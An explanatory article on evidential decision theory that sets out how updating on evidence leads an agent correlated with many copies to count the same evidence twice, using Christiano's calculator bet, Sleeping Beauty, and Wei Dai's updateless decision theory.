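# Updateless and Updateful Evidential Decision Theory: Counting Evidence Twice in Correlated Decisions

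## What are evidential decision theory, updating and correlated decisions?

An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) picks the act with the highest expected utility, conditional on the agent choosing it. Less formally, it picks the act it would be happiest to learn it had chosen. An agent that follows the main rival, causal decision theory (CDT), picks the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. The two theories agree about most ordinary choices, but they can disagree when a choice is evidence about something it cannot influence, such as the choice of another agent who reasons in the same way.

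An EDT agent faces a further difficulty when it learns from experience. An observation can raise the agent's credence (its degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1) in some hypothesis. If the observation is also more common when the hypothesis is true, then in that case more agents will have made it and will now choose alike. Counting both effects uses the same evidence twice, which is called double-updating. In the usual example, an agent bets on a mathematical statement after a slightly unreliable calculator outputs "true". A double-updating agent accepts odds that lose money on average, judged from before the evidence arrived. Some writers conclude that an EDT agent should not update at all. Others defend updating, and according to a recent argument, correlations with very distant agents would stop most of the bad bets anyway.

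### Expected utility by evidence and by cause

An expected utility is a weighted average of how good the possible outcomes of an act are. EDT and CDT differ only over the weights. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the evidential version as

$$EU_e(A) = \sum_i U(O_i)\,Cr(S_i \mid A)$$

Here $O_i$ is the outcome of act $A$ if the world is in state $S_i$, $U$ measures how much the agent values that outcome, and $Cr(S_i \mid A)$ is the agent's credence in the state given that it performs $A$.

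The chapter's example is a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. If she spends the week studying, which is dull, passing has utility 1 and failing has utility −8. If she spends it having fun, passing has utility 5 and failing has utility −2. The expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study. The probabilities in this calculation have to depend on the act. If she used the same probability of passing for both acts, not studying would have the higher expected utility whatever that probability was, because she prefers the week of fun whether she passes or fails.

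CDT gives the same answer here, since studying causes passing. But under CDT, an act can change the weights only through what it causes. If the act has no influence on a state, the agent uses its plain credence in that state, even if the act is strong evidence for it. Paul Weirich defends this in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causal Decision Theory*, arguing that a good decision aims at a good outcome, not at evidence of one.

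The two rules recommend different actions in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. Suppose the agent is a computer program, and someone runs a second instance of it in another room on exactly the same inputs. Each instance must confess or stay silent, and each cares only about its own prison term. The table shows the chapter's payoffs, with the agent's own years in prison as negative utilities.

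| | The copy confesses | The copy stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent confesses** | −5 | 0 |
| **The agent stays silent** | −8 | −1 |

An EDT agent compares only two cells, because its copy does whatever it does. Silence gives −1 and confession gives −5, so it stays silent. A CDT agent reasons that its choice cannot affect its copy's. It assigns a fixed credence $p$ to the copy confessing, so it expects −5$p$ from confessing and −1 − 7$p$ from silence. Confessing is better by 1 + 2$p$, which is positive for every $p$, so it confesses. Its copy does the same, and each serves five years instead of the one year they would have served if both had stayed silent.

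Defenders of EDT consider that result nearly decisive, because the CDT agent gives weight to outcomes (one confesses, the other doesn't) that it knows will not happen. Defenders of CDT answer that the agent would still have served less time by confessing, whatever the copy did, and that it is a mistake to stay silent just to get good news about the copy. David Lewis called this "managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think that Lewis was right about EDT but chose the wrong case to show it. Lewis relied on Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor fills a box with money only if it foresees that the agent will leave a second, smaller prize. Several theories that reject EDT also recommend leaving the smaller prize, so someone can object to news management in general and still stay silent against a copy.

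The correlation need not be perfect. If the agent is 80% confident that its partner will match its choice, silence has an expected utility of −2.4 and confession −4. With these payoffs, silence has the higher expected utility as long as the probability of a match is above two thirds.

### Updating in odds form

Updating is the revision of a credence in the light of evidence. The prior is the credence before the evidence and the posterior is the credence after it. In between comes the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes's theorem is simplest in odds:

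$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}$$

A fair coin determines which of two bags of marbles an agent gets. Three quarters of the marbles in the "red bag" are red, compared with one quarter in the "blue bag". The prior odds on the red bag are therefore 1:1. The agent draws a red marble, which is three times as likely from the red bag, so the posterior odds are 3:1, a credence of 75%. If the agent puts the marble back and draws red again, it multiplies the odds by three again and reaches 9:1, or 90%. An agent that drew only one red marble but multiplied by three twice would also reach 9:1, but the second multiplication would be unjustified.

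An agent's odds for a claim determine which bets on it the agent should accept. If the odds are 3:1 in favor, an agent that values money in proportion to its amount should risk up to 3 dollars to win 1. At that stake the expected gain is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, and any larger stake makes it negative.

### Acts, policies and the moment of judgement

Taking such a bet after seeing a red marble is an act. A policy is a map from observations to acts, for example "bet on the red bag after a red marble, decline after a blue one". An agent can have a policy before drawing anything. Whether the act or the policy is good depends partly on whether one judges it ex ante, using the prior before the evidence arrives, or afterwards, using the posterior.

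In the marble case, the agent makes the same choice whether it decides before or after seeing the marble. Suppose it can risk 2 dollars to win 1 by betting that it holds the red bag. After it draws a red marble, the bet is worth 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.25 dollars. Before the draw, there is a 3/8 chance that it holds the red bag and will draw red, and a 1/8 chance that it holds the blue bag and will draw red. The policy of betting after a red marble is therefore worth 3/8 × 1 − 1/8 × 2 = 0.125 dollars. This is the later figure multiplied by one half, the chance of drawing red, and multiplying by a positive constant cannot change which option is better.

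The agreement depends on the fact that what the agent does after drawing a red marble affects only the cases in which it draws one. The equivalent condition fails in a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for 100 dollars. On heads, it pays the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the 100 on tails. Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of 4,950 dollars. Once the agent has seen tails, paying only costs it 100 dollars. Paying is therefore the better choice when judged before the toss and the worse one when judged after seeing tails, so the agent needs some view about which judgement to follow.

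Each of the two views has a corresponding version of EDT. An updateful EDT agent first conditions its beliefs on everything it has observed, then compares the acts still open to it. An updateless EDT agent compares acts or policies using its prior. The essay *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* makes a similar distinction and adds that committing to a policy is also an act, but only an agent that has not yet seen the evidence can commit in time. An updateful agent may therefore bind itself in advance to something it would later refuse to do if it were still free.

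An updateless agent still uses what it observes. The researcher Lukas Finnveden gives the example of an agent that sees a blue sky (Finnveden, in *Lukas Finnveden's Shortform*). The agent uses this observation to recognise that it is deciding what agents like itself who have seen a blue sky will do. It then asks which act by those agents would be best according to the prior, without ruling out worlds where the sky is another colour.

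### Why a large universe would contain copies

A large enough universe would already contain a second instance of the agent, so nobody would need to build one. Garriga and Vilenkin, in *Many worlds in one*, start from inflation, the theory that space once went through a burst of extremely fast expansion. On their account, inflation generically leaves behind a spatially infinite region, and Earth lies in such a region. It has room for infinitely many volumes as large as the observable universe. They argue that only finitely many histories can occur in each volume. *The Principle of Mediocrity* (2011) explains that quantum uncertainty makes positions that are too close together indistinguishable even in principle, so moving a chair by a centimetre, half a centimetre, a quarter, and so on doesn't produce endlessly many different histories. Because there are infinitely many volumes and only finitely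 many possible histories, histories must repeat.

That does not yet guarantee that any particular history repeats, since an infinite space could contain only copies of the same galaxy. In *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin show that, with probability 1, every history that breaks no strict conservation law happens infinitely often, because the regions develop independently and quantum mechanics gives each such history a nonzero probability. They also show that the frequency of each history, measured in larger and larger spheres, equals its probability. Later calculations use this result. If physical chance decides which marble comes out of the red bag, then three quarters of all the copies with a red bag draw a red marble and one quarter draw a blue one.

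It also follows that variants vastly outnumber exact duplicates, since someone with a slightly different memory or a different job is far more likely to arise. Tegmark (2003), in *Parallel Universes*, estimates that the nearest exact copy of a given person is very roughly $10^{10^{29}}$ metres away, while the most distant visible objects are about $4 \times 10^{26}$ metres away. No signal will pass between the person and the copy, so whatever links their decisions is not causal influence.

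One can doubt the argument's premises. *About the Infinite Repetition of Histories in Space* (2013) lists those behind Garriga and Vilenkin's version: space is infinite and homogeneous, each region divides into finitely many cells, and one interpretation of quantum mechanics (decoherent histories) describes that division correctly. Astronomers can test whether space is infinite only indirectly, by measuring its curvature. A positively curved ("closed") universe is finite, like the surface of a ball. A flat or negatively curved ("open") universe is infinite in the simplest case, though Tegmark points out that general relativity also permits finite spaces connected like a doughnut.

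Current data slightly disfavor a closed universe. In *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe*, Turner, Dhawan and colleagues (2026) combined three samples of supernovae with measurements of how galaxies and gas cluster. They found values of the curvature parameter between 0.22 and 0.33 (zero means flat, positive means open), about two standard deviations from flat. When they left out the nearer supernovae, the preference for an open universe weakened in all three samples, and one central value turned negative. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026), from the survey that supplied the clustering data, reports a similar two-sigma preference and treats it as consistent with a flat universe. An infinite universe therefore remains a serious possibility, but no one has established it, and a measurement inside the observable region probably never could.

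There could be correlated agents even in a finite universe. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) consider this case first in *The Evidentialist's Wager*, citing an estimate that Earth alone could sustain $10^{16}$ further lives of normal length, and another of $10^{54}$ life-years if life eventually becomes mostly digital. Among so many people, some will presumably approach decisions much as a given person does today.

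### Impartial values and the sum over agents

Whether any of this should affect a decision depends on what the agent cares about. In examples from Knobe and colleagues, someone who wants to go jogging wants to go herself, so her duplicates' jogging doesn't satisfy her desire. A father who comforts his crying daughter cares about this child, however many identical girls are crying elsewhere. But someone who gives money to a bird charity to increase the total number of goldfinches, or who wants as much happiness as possible to exist, has no reason to discount distant results. Such a person has impartial values, which means they care about the total outcome for everyone, whoever brings it about.

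Impartial values alone do not make EDT and CDT disagree. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent that cared about the combined sentence would stay silent under either rule, because its silence lowers the total whatever the copy does. Impartial values matter in combination with EDT, as MacAskill and colleagues show with a charitable version of Newcomb's problem. Box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B holds ten doses if a 99% reliable predictor foresaw that the agent would take only box B, and is otherwise empty. EDT favors taking only box B, by 8.8 expected lives (9.9 against 1.1), while CDT favors taking both, by exactly one life. If a thousand exact copies elsewhere face the same boxes, an EDT agent that takes only box B learns that they have almost certainly done well too, so its stakes grow about a thousandfold, while a CDT agent's stakes remain one life.

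An impartial EDT agent cannot decline to do this sum. The formula for $EU_e$ asks how good the whole outcome is on the supposition that the agent performs the act, and the whole outcome includes what everyone correlated with it does. For each such agent one can write

$$\text{contribution} = \big[P(\text{they do it} \mid \text{I do it}) - P(\text{they do it} \mid \text{I don't})\big] \times v$$

where $v$ is the value of their doing it rather than not. The bracket is 1 for a perfect copy, but small brackets add up. In the charitable case, 1,025 agents whose probability of taking one box rises by only a single percentage point contribute as much as 10.25 perfect copies.

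Some contributions can be negative. MacAskill and colleagues imagine an evil twin who makes the same choice but gives the proceeds to a harmful cause. They also allow that some agents may be anti-correlated, meaning they tend to do the opposite. They think it is a fair inductive guess that correlated agents outnumber anti-correlated ones, unless the agent deciding has reason to consider itself unusual. Nobody has observed these minds, but it would be stranger to assume that the two groups balance exactly.

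Knobe and colleagues recognise the decision problem but avoid it by explicitly presupposing CDT. They describe a novelist who can work on a book or watch television, and who knows that infinitely many counterparts face the same choice. Infinitely many will work and infinitely many won't, whatever the novelist does. But most will probably choose as the novelist does, so deciding to work maximises the expected share who work. Knobe and colleagues consider it a mistake to aim at this, because the novelist has no causal effect on the counterparts. Without the presupposition of CDT, the counterparts become relevant to the decision again.

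Infinite totals are hard to compare. If there are already infinitely many goldfinches, no act increases their number, and if infinitely many copies save one life each, the total is no smaller than if they save ten each. One solution, which MacAskill and colleagues take from earlier work on infinite ethics, is to compare two acts within ever larger regions around the agent and prefer the act that does better in every region beyond some size. However, this method can rank one world above another merely because the same people, with the same welfare, are in different places. Most discussions of double-updating take the simpler approach of assuming a very large but finite number of agents, $N$.

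### Copies, differing copies and distant strangers

Two agents are correlated when the choice of one is evidence about the choice of the other, and there are different kinds of correlated agents. An exact copy has the same history, has made the same observations and faces the same decision. In the marble case, it also drew a red marble and can also bet on the red bag. Because it is an exact copy, its choice almost certainly matches the agent's. However, Garriga and Vilenkin note that regions with identical histories so far need not stay identical, and if chance plays a part in the decision itself, some copies will choose differently.

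A copy with different observations shared the agent's past until the draw but then drew a blue marble. The bets on offer determine how much evidence the agent's act provides about this copy's act. If only those who drew red may bet, the copy has nothing to decide. But if everyone may bet on the bag that their own marble favours, the agent's willingness to bet at given odds is good evidence that the copy will bet too, even though they are betting on different bags. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* therefore distinguishes agents who share one's exact evidence from agents who take the same action, and notes that these groups may differ. Some verdicts about EDT depend on which group one counts.

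The most remote correlated agents face a different dilemma. For example, a farmer on another planet might have an unreliable frost warning and need to decide whether to cover the crops. The farmer has never heard of the marbles and shares no memories with the person drawing them, but the two may handle evidence in the same way. If so, one of them deciding to stake more than the evidence supports is some evidence that the other will too. The link between any two such agents is likely to be weak, but there may be enormously many of them. The person drawing marbles has not seen the frost warning. Finnveden points out that an agent usually knows so little about these faraway dilemmas that its position towards them is still ex ante, even if it has updated on everything in its own.

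## How does updateful EDT come to count the same evidence twice?

The standard example of double-updating involves copies of an agent that have seen the same thing and face the same bet. In *EDT with updating double counts*, Paul Christiano imagines an agent that wonders whether a mathematical statement X is true. X might be the claim that some perfect square leaves a remainder of 139,926 when divided by 314,159. The agent can't work this out unaided, so it starts with a credence of 50%. Its calculator gives the right answer 99% of the time and errs at random the other 1%. The calculator shows "true". Someone then offers the agent a bet that pays 1 dollar if X is true and costs 1,000 dollars if X is false.

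An agent with no copies to think about should refuse the bet. A display of "true" is 99 times as likely if X is true as if X is false, so seeing it moves the agent's odds on X from 1:1 to 99:1, a credence of 99%. The bet's expected value is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01 dollars. At that credence, the agent should risk at most $99 to win $1.

### The calculator bet with copies

Christiano then makes four assumptions:

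- The agent has impartial values. Its utility is the total number of dollars that all its copies earn.
- The universe is very big, and $N$ copies of the agent face exactly this decision.
- The agent handles uncertainty about mathematics in the same way as uncertainty about anything else, so it can give X a probability and revise it.
- The agent updates on what it has observed, and only then compares the expected utilities of its acts.

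Now the agent works out what accepting would be worth. Its choice matches the choice of every copy whose calculator also shows "true". If X is true, 99% of the calculators are showing "true", so 0.99$N$ copies accept and each wins a dollar. If X is false, only the faulty 1% show "true", so 0.01$N$ copies accept and each loses 1,000 dollars, a total loss of 10$N$. The agent has already updated, so it gives these two cases weights of 99% and 1%:

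$$0.99 \times 0.99N - 0.01 \times 10N \approx +0.88N$$

Declining is worth nothing, so the agent accepts. But the same policy looks terrible ex ante. Before any calculator has shown anything, X is as likely to be false as true, and the policy of accepting after "true" is worth

$$0.5 \times 0.99N - 0.5 \times 10N \approx -4.5N$$

This agrees with the figure for a lone agent. On average, half the copies see "true", and each of them expects to lose 9.01 dollars, which averages to about 4.5 dollars per copy across all copies.

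Given its updated beliefs and impartial values, the agent correctly calculates that accepting has the higher expected utility. But it uses the calculator's display twice, once to treat the good case as more probable and again to treat it as bigger. Finnveden counts results like this among the "surely-avoidable accounting errors", and finds them more worrying than the exotic puzzles about predictors because they arise in mundane situations.

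### Why the likelihood ratio is squared

Let $L$ be the number of dollars the agent must risk to win one. It accepts the bet as long as 0.99 × 0.99$N$ is larger than 0.01 × 0.01$N$ × $L$, which holds up to $L$ = 9,801 and corresponds to a credence of about 99.99%. The policy of accepting breaks even ex ante where 0.5 × 0.99$N$ equals 0.5 × 0.01$N$ × $L$, which gives $L$ = 99. The number of copies, $N$, cancels out of both calculations. The agent therefore accepts a bet that loses money on average whenever the stake is between 99 and 9,801 dollars. Just below the upper limit, the average loss is about 48.50 dollars per copy.

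The agent also refuses good bets. Suppose someone offers it the other side of the original wager, in which it pays 1 dollar if X is true and receives 1,000 dollars if X is false. Ex ante this bet is worth about +4.5$N$, but the updateful EDT agent values it at −0.88$N$ and declines.

The number 9,801 is 99 squared, and the same thing happens with any hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$. Out of $N$ copies, about $P(E \mid H)N$ see the evidence if $H$ is true and about $P(E \mid \neg H)N$ see it if $H$ is false. An updateful EDT agent weights the first number by its posterior for $H$ and the second by its posterior for $\neg H$, so the highest stake it will accept is

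$$L = \frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \left(\frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}\right)^2$$

The prior odds appear once, as they should, but the likelihood ratio appears twice, once through the agent's credence and once through the number of correlated agents. An agent that counted the ratio only once would stop at 99 dollars in the calculator case. Christiano holds that adding up over copies is inherent in EDT, so he attributes the double counting to updating. This leads to the updateless calculation.

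Squaring does little harm when evidence is weak, since a likelihood ratio of 1.1 becomes only 1.21. But the error grows quickly as evidence accumulates. In the marble example, if a single coin toss gives every copy the same kind of bag, then after one red marble the agent will risk up to 9 dollars, instead of 3, to win 1 dollar. After a second red marble, it will risk up to 81 dollars instead of 9.

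A footnote in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) describes the same double count in the Sleeping Beauty problem, where one person takes the place of the copies. Experimenters toss a fair coin and put Beauty to sleep. They wake her on Monday and, if the coin landed tails, again on Tuesday. She can't tell the awakenings apart. Each time she wakes, she must choose Left, which pays 5 if the coin landed heads, or Right, which pays 2 if it landed tails. Always choosing Left is worth 1/2 × 5 = 2.5 ex ante, and always choosing Right is worth 1/2 × 2 × 2 = 2, so Left is better.

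Now suppose Beauty is a "thirder", who on waking gives heads a credence of 1/3 because tails produces twice as many awakenings. If she also follows EDT, she reasons that on tails she will make the same choice twice. She values Left at 1/3 × 5 = 5/3 and Right at 2/3 × 2 × 2 = 8/3, so she chooses Right. The two awakenings have both raised her credence in tails and doubled her winnings on tails.

Updateful EDT can count the same evidence twice even when there is no puzzle about counting observers. In the calculator bet, there are $N$ copies whether X is true or false, and only the share that has seen "true" changes. Sleeping Beauty alone would not establish this, because the number of decisions there depends on the coin.

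### Which assumptions the result needs

An agent that cares only about its own winnings refuses the calculator bet. Its copies still choose as it does, but it gives their money no value, so its expected gain from betting is −9.01 dollars, the same as a lone agent's. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* points out that the complaint therefore holds only for agents that are altruistic toward others in the same position. But a little altruism is enough. Suppose there are a million copies, including the agent, and it values a dollar won by another copy at one cent. About 990,000 copies bet if X is true and about 10,000 if X is false. Even at one cent per dollar, the other copies' money matters far more than the agent's own, so the agent will risk about 9,706 dollars to win 1.

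Impartial values, in the sense used here, concern the copies' total winnings, so the agent's limit depends on the size of the group. If the agent instead cared about the average winnings of the copies that bet, group size would not matter and its limit would be 99 dollars.

The universe doesn't need to be large. Suppose there is just one other copy, and its calculator errs independently. The agent knows that its own calculator showed "true", so the expected number of bettors is 1.99 if X is true and 1.01 if X is false. This raises the highest acceptable stake from 99 dollars to about 195. With ten other copies the limit is 981 dollars, and with eleven it passes 1,000, so the agent takes the original bet. With a hundred it is 4,950.

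This double counting requires the calculators' errors to be independent. Suppose instead that all the calculators run the same program, with a 1% chance of a bug that makes every one of them show the wrong answer. When the agent sees "true", all $N$ copies see it and bet, so the number of bets no longer depends on whether X is true. Accepting is worth 0.99$N$ − 0.01 × 1,000$N$ = −9.01$N$, so the agent refuses. A comment under Christiano's post makes the related point that the split between the two groups depends on what kind of randomness corrupts the calculator and what kind of large universe contains the copies.

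The assumption about mathematics matters because a mathematical statement is either true everywhere or false everywhere, so all the copies that bet on X win or lose together. Suppose instead that each copy tosses its own fair coin, reads it with a 99% reliable sensor, and can bet on heads when the sensor shows "heads". In a large universe, about half the coins land heads. About 0.495$N$ copies read "heads" correctly and 0.005$N$ read it wrongly. If they all bet, they win 0.495$N$ dollars and lose 5$N$, for a net result of about −4.5$N$, the same as the ex ante figure. Here even an updateful EDT agent declines, because its sensor reading is evidence about its own coin but not about how many copies are in its position with a coin that landed heads.

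So double-updating requires a fact that all the copies share, but it needn't be mathematical. A reader who dislikes assigning probabilities to mathematical statements could instead use the Hubble constant, the present rate at which the universe expands. A comment under Christiano's post suggests this kind of substitution for a similar example about proofs.

The fourth assumption is that the agent updates before it compares acts. If it keeps its 50% credence in X and still counts the copies, it gets −4.5$N$ and declines.

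The argument also assumes EDT. A CDT agent counts only its own bet, so it has to update for the evidence to affect that bet. Without updating, it would treat X as an even chance and risk no more than 1 dollar to win 1. Another comment under Christiano's post, replying to a question about this, calls the argument a case against updating in every non-causal decision theory. An agent that considers what follows logically from its own algorithm choosing an act will add up over the same copies as an EDT agent, so it will also square the likelihood ratio if it updates.

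The copies' decisions need only be weakly correlated. If the agent's accepting raises each copy's chance of accepting by one percentage point, then with a million copies its limit is the same 9,706 dollars as the one-cent altruist's. But if the decisions are uncorrelated, updating once gives the right odds, and an agent that refuses to update makes the opposite mistake, which *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* describes as failing to "single-count".

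### The copies that saw the opposite answer

The analysis so far leaves out the copies whose calculators showed "false". Christiano allows that the agent's decision may be correlated with theirs, but he ignores them because he thinks they don't change the conclusion. Some commenters disagree. Suppose those copies can make the opposite bet, which pays 1 dollar if X is false and costs 1,000 dollars if X is true. Their situation is the same as the agent's with "true" and "false" swapped, so the agent's choice is good evidence about theirs, just as it was about the choices of the copies that drew a blue marble.

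If one choice settles what both groups do, all $N$ copies bet on whatever their own calculators show. When X is true, the 0.99$N$ copies that saw "true" win a dollar each and the 0.01$N$ that saw "false" lose 1,000 each. When X is false, the groups change places but the numbers stay the same. Either way the total is

$$0.99N - 10N = -9.01N$$

The agent declines, and its limit is 99 dollars again. Its credence in X no longer affects the answer, because the total doesn't depend on whether X is true. The agent has still updated, but the evidence now counts only once, through the shares of copies that are right and wrong.

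One commenter draws the opposite conclusion from this comparison, that the agent should take the original bet. With only the "true" group betting, nobody can lose money if X is true, and the commenter thinks the agent is right to count this as a real improvement. It is one, but ex ante it only halves the loss, from about 9 dollars per copy to about 4.5. Removing the "false" group also removes the people who would win if X is false. The agent gives that case a weight of only 1%, so their absence barely affects its estimate.

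The two groups may also be only partly linked. Let $c$ be the amount by which the agent's accepting raises the probability that a copy in the other group accepts its own mirror-image bet. With many copies, and a perfect match within the agent's own group, the highest acceptable stake is

$$L = \frac{0.9801 + 0.0099c}{0.0001 + 0.0099c}$$

| Link to the other group ($c$) | Most the agent will risk to win 1 dollar |
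|---|---|
| 0 | 9,801 |
| 0.01 | about 4,926 |
| 0.1 | about 900 |
| 0.5 | about 195 |
| 1 | 99 |

A link of only about 9% is enough to make the agent turn down the 1,000-dollar bet, because in the case it thinks likely, where X is true, the other group has few members but each would lose 1,000 dollars. However, the agent's limit is exactly right only if the link is perfect.

*A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) relies on a very similar link, in which an act can be evidence about what the agent would do with different but "symmetric" information. The copies that saw "false" fit that description well. However, Conitzer uses the symmetry to construct a sure loss for EDT agents, so correlation across different observations doesn't always improve their bets.

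The repair in the calculator case also depends on the prior being 50%. Suppose the agent started at 90% and each group could risk 200 dollars to win 1. The correct limit is 891 dollars after "true" and 11 after "false", so the best policy is to accept after "true" and decline after "false". If the agent still treated both groups as making one choice, it would use a limit of 99 dollars for both and turn down the good bet after "true". But it would have little reason to treat them that way, since the two groups no longer face equally good bets.

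A bigger limitation is that the mirror-image bet has to be available. If the bookmaker approaches only those who saw "true", the others have nothing to decide, and the limit returns to 9,801 dollars. The problem remains even if the bookmaker treats the groups equally in advance, by tossing one coin for the whole universe to decide whether to offer bets only to the "true" group or only to the "false" group. An agent that receives an offer knows that the other group has received none, so it double-updates as before. If every region had its own coin toss, both groups would be betting somewhere, and the correlation between them would again prevent the error. Whether updateful EDT gets the calculator bet wrong therefore depends on which agents the agent's choice is evidence about and on what those agents can do. When nobody offers the mirror-image bet, correlations with people in quite different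 dilemmas may make up for its absence.

### How reinforcement learners could acquire the same habit

A comment under Christiano's post uses the single coin toss to argue that a program could learn double-updating from experience, without anyone building EDT into it. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and becomes more likely to repeat those followed by reward. The comment's example has many identical copies of one learning program. They share the random seed that decides when to experiment, so they try the same things at the same time. Each copy's reward is proportional to an impartial measure of how well things have gone, which here can be everyone's total winnings. The copies play the calculator game repeatedly, and in each round only one of the two groups, chosen at random, may bet.

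Suppose there are 100 copies, and in every round 99 calculators are right and one is wrong. In half the rounds, the offer goes to the 99 copies with the right answer. If they bet, they win 99 dollars in total, and each of them receives a reward of 99. In the other half, the offer goes to the single copy with the wrong answer. If it bets, it loses 1,000 dollars, and only that copy receives a reward of −1,000. Over one round of each kind, the rewards for betting add up to 99 × 99 − 1,000 = 8,801 across 100 decisions, an average of +88.01. This is the value of +0.88$N$ that the updateful EDT agent calculated, with $N$ = 100. Not betting brings no reward, so the copies learn to bet.

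Meanwhile, they lose an average of $450.50 per round. The losses are large, but few copies can learn from them, whereas every win reinforces betting in 99 copies at once.

The error requires both the shared reward and the shared seed. If each copy received only its own reward, it would win 1 dollar on 99% of its bets and lose 1,000 dollars on the rest. It would average −9.01 dollars per bet and learn to decline. If the copies shared the total but experimented independently, the others' results would be the same on average whether or not a given copy bet. Betting would again lower the average reward by 9.01 dollars, so the copies would learn to decline. A trainer could also prevent the error by keeping one record per round instead of one per decision, because a loss would then have the same weight however few copies had bet.

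## What does an updateless agent calculate instead?

Christiano's remedy for double-updating keeps the sum over copies and drops the update. An updateful EDT agent that has observed $o$ picks the act $a$ with the highest value of

$$E[U \mid \text{I do } a,\ \text{I observed } o]$$

An updateless EDT agent picks the act with the highest value of

$$E_{\text{prior}}[U \mid \text{agents like me who observe } o \text{ do } a]$$

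Here $E$ is the expected utility conditional on whatever is to the right of the bar. In the second formula, the observation only identifies whose act the agent is choosing, as the blue sky does in Finnveden's example.

### What observation still does

Take the marbles again, with a single coin toss that gives all $N$ copies the same kind of bag. Those who draw a red marble may risk $L$ dollars to win 1 by betting on the red bag. An updateless agent that has drawn red keeps the red bag at one half. If the copies have red bags, ¾$N$ of them bet and win. If they have blue bags, ¼$N$ bet and lose. Accepting is worth

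$$\tfrac12 \times \tfrac34 N - \tfrac12 \times \tfrac14 N \times L$$

which is positive up to $L$ = 3, the correct limit. The updateful agent went up to 9. If the copies that drew blue could bet on the red bag too, an updateless agent among them would do the same sum for its own group and stop at a third of a dollar. The two agents use the same probability for the red bag but accept very different bets, because the evidence affects the size of the group that is betting. A lone agent gets the same limits, with ¾ and ¼ as the chances that it will be there to bet at all.

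An updateless agent will pay for evidence, even though the evidence never changes the probabilities in its formula. Suppose it can bet 1 dollar at even odds on either answer to Christiano's mathematical question. Without the calculator, such a bet is worth nothing on average, because the agent gives each answer a probability of 50%. The policy of betting on whatever answer the calculator shows wins 99 times in 100, so it is worth 98 cents on average, and the agent should pay up to that much to use the calculator.

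### Wei Dai's programs

The idea is older than Christiano's argument. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Vladimir Nesov introduced counterfactual mugging in March 2009, and Wei Dai published *Towards a New Decision Theory* that August, before anyone called the proposal updateless decision theory (UDT).

Dai models the agent as a program $S$ that receives an input $X$, containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output $Y$. The world is a larger program that runs $S$. Since the agent doesn't know which program the world is, it considers many. For each possible output, it works out how those programs would run if $S$ returned that output on input $X$, and it returns the output with the highest expected utility. If a world program runs $S$ on $X$ in a thousand places, all thousand runs return the same output, so the calculation already includes the sum over copies.

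The agent doesn't rule out any world programs when it receives the input $X$. Some programs never run $S$ on $X$ and don't depend on its output in any other way. These contribute the same amount to every option, so the agent can ignore them without setting their probabilities to zero and scaling up the rest. In counterfactual mugging, the program in which the coin lands the other way does depend on the output, through the predictor, so the agent counts it and pays.

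Dai also shows how an updateless agent can reproduce ordinary Bayesian predictions. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. Suppose the first ball was red. Half of all possible orders begin with red, and in four ninths of those the second ball is also red. The output with the best average score for the input "one red so far" is therefore 4/9, the same probability that conditioning on the first draw gives. The orders that begin with white don't affect this choice, because the agent's answer to this input makes no difference to its score in them.

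The agent needs probabilities for how the world programs would run. In Dai's design, a "mathematical intuition" supplies them, but this is a placeholder, and how it would work remains an open problem.

### One act or a whole policy

The updateless formula above evaluates a single act for a single observation, and so did Dai's first version. Dai later found that this can fail when agents with different observations need to coordinate. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out both versions. Let $E$ now stand for one complete way in which all the world programs might run, and let $M$ be the probability that the mathematical intuition assigns to it. The first version (UDT1) chooses the best output $Y$ for the input $X$ it has received, and the revised version (UDT1.1) chooses the best map $f$ from all inputs to outputs:

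$$EU_X(Y) = \sum_E M(X, Y, E)\,U(E) \qquad\qquad EU(f) = \sum_E M(f, E)\,U(E)$$

A UDT1.1 agent does the second calculation without looking at its input. It then looks up what the best map prescribes for that input.

The LessWrong article *Updateless Decision Theory* describes a simple case in which UDT1 and UDT1.1 agents choose differently. Someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers it a choice of 10 or 20 dollars. The agent gets nothing if a simulation shows that it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. Suppose the agent sees heads, thinks it 90% likely that it would have taken 10 dollars on tails, and doesn't regard its present choice as evidence about that. Taking 10 dollars then has an expected value of 9 dollars and taking 20 has an expected value of 2, so a UDT1 agent takes 10. A UDT1.1 agent compares whole maps from coin results to choices,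 finds that taking 20 dollars on either result is best, and takes 20.

Strong correlation doesn't always help. In Dai's example, two copies numbered 1 and 2 must each choose A or B, and each receives $10 only if they choose differently. If the agent expects its copy to make the same choice, both letters look worthless. If it expects its copy to make the opposite choice, both letters look equally good, so both copies may choose A. Choosing a map such as "A if I am number 1, B if I am number 2" solves the problem, provided both copies break ties the same way.

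An updateless agent can also compare maps to decide the 200-dollar version of the calculator bet, in which X starts at 90%. Before the display is seen, betting only after "true" has an expected gain of about 69 cents per copy, while betting after either display has an expected loss of about $1.01. The agent can calculate this without deciding how closely the two groups' choices are linked.

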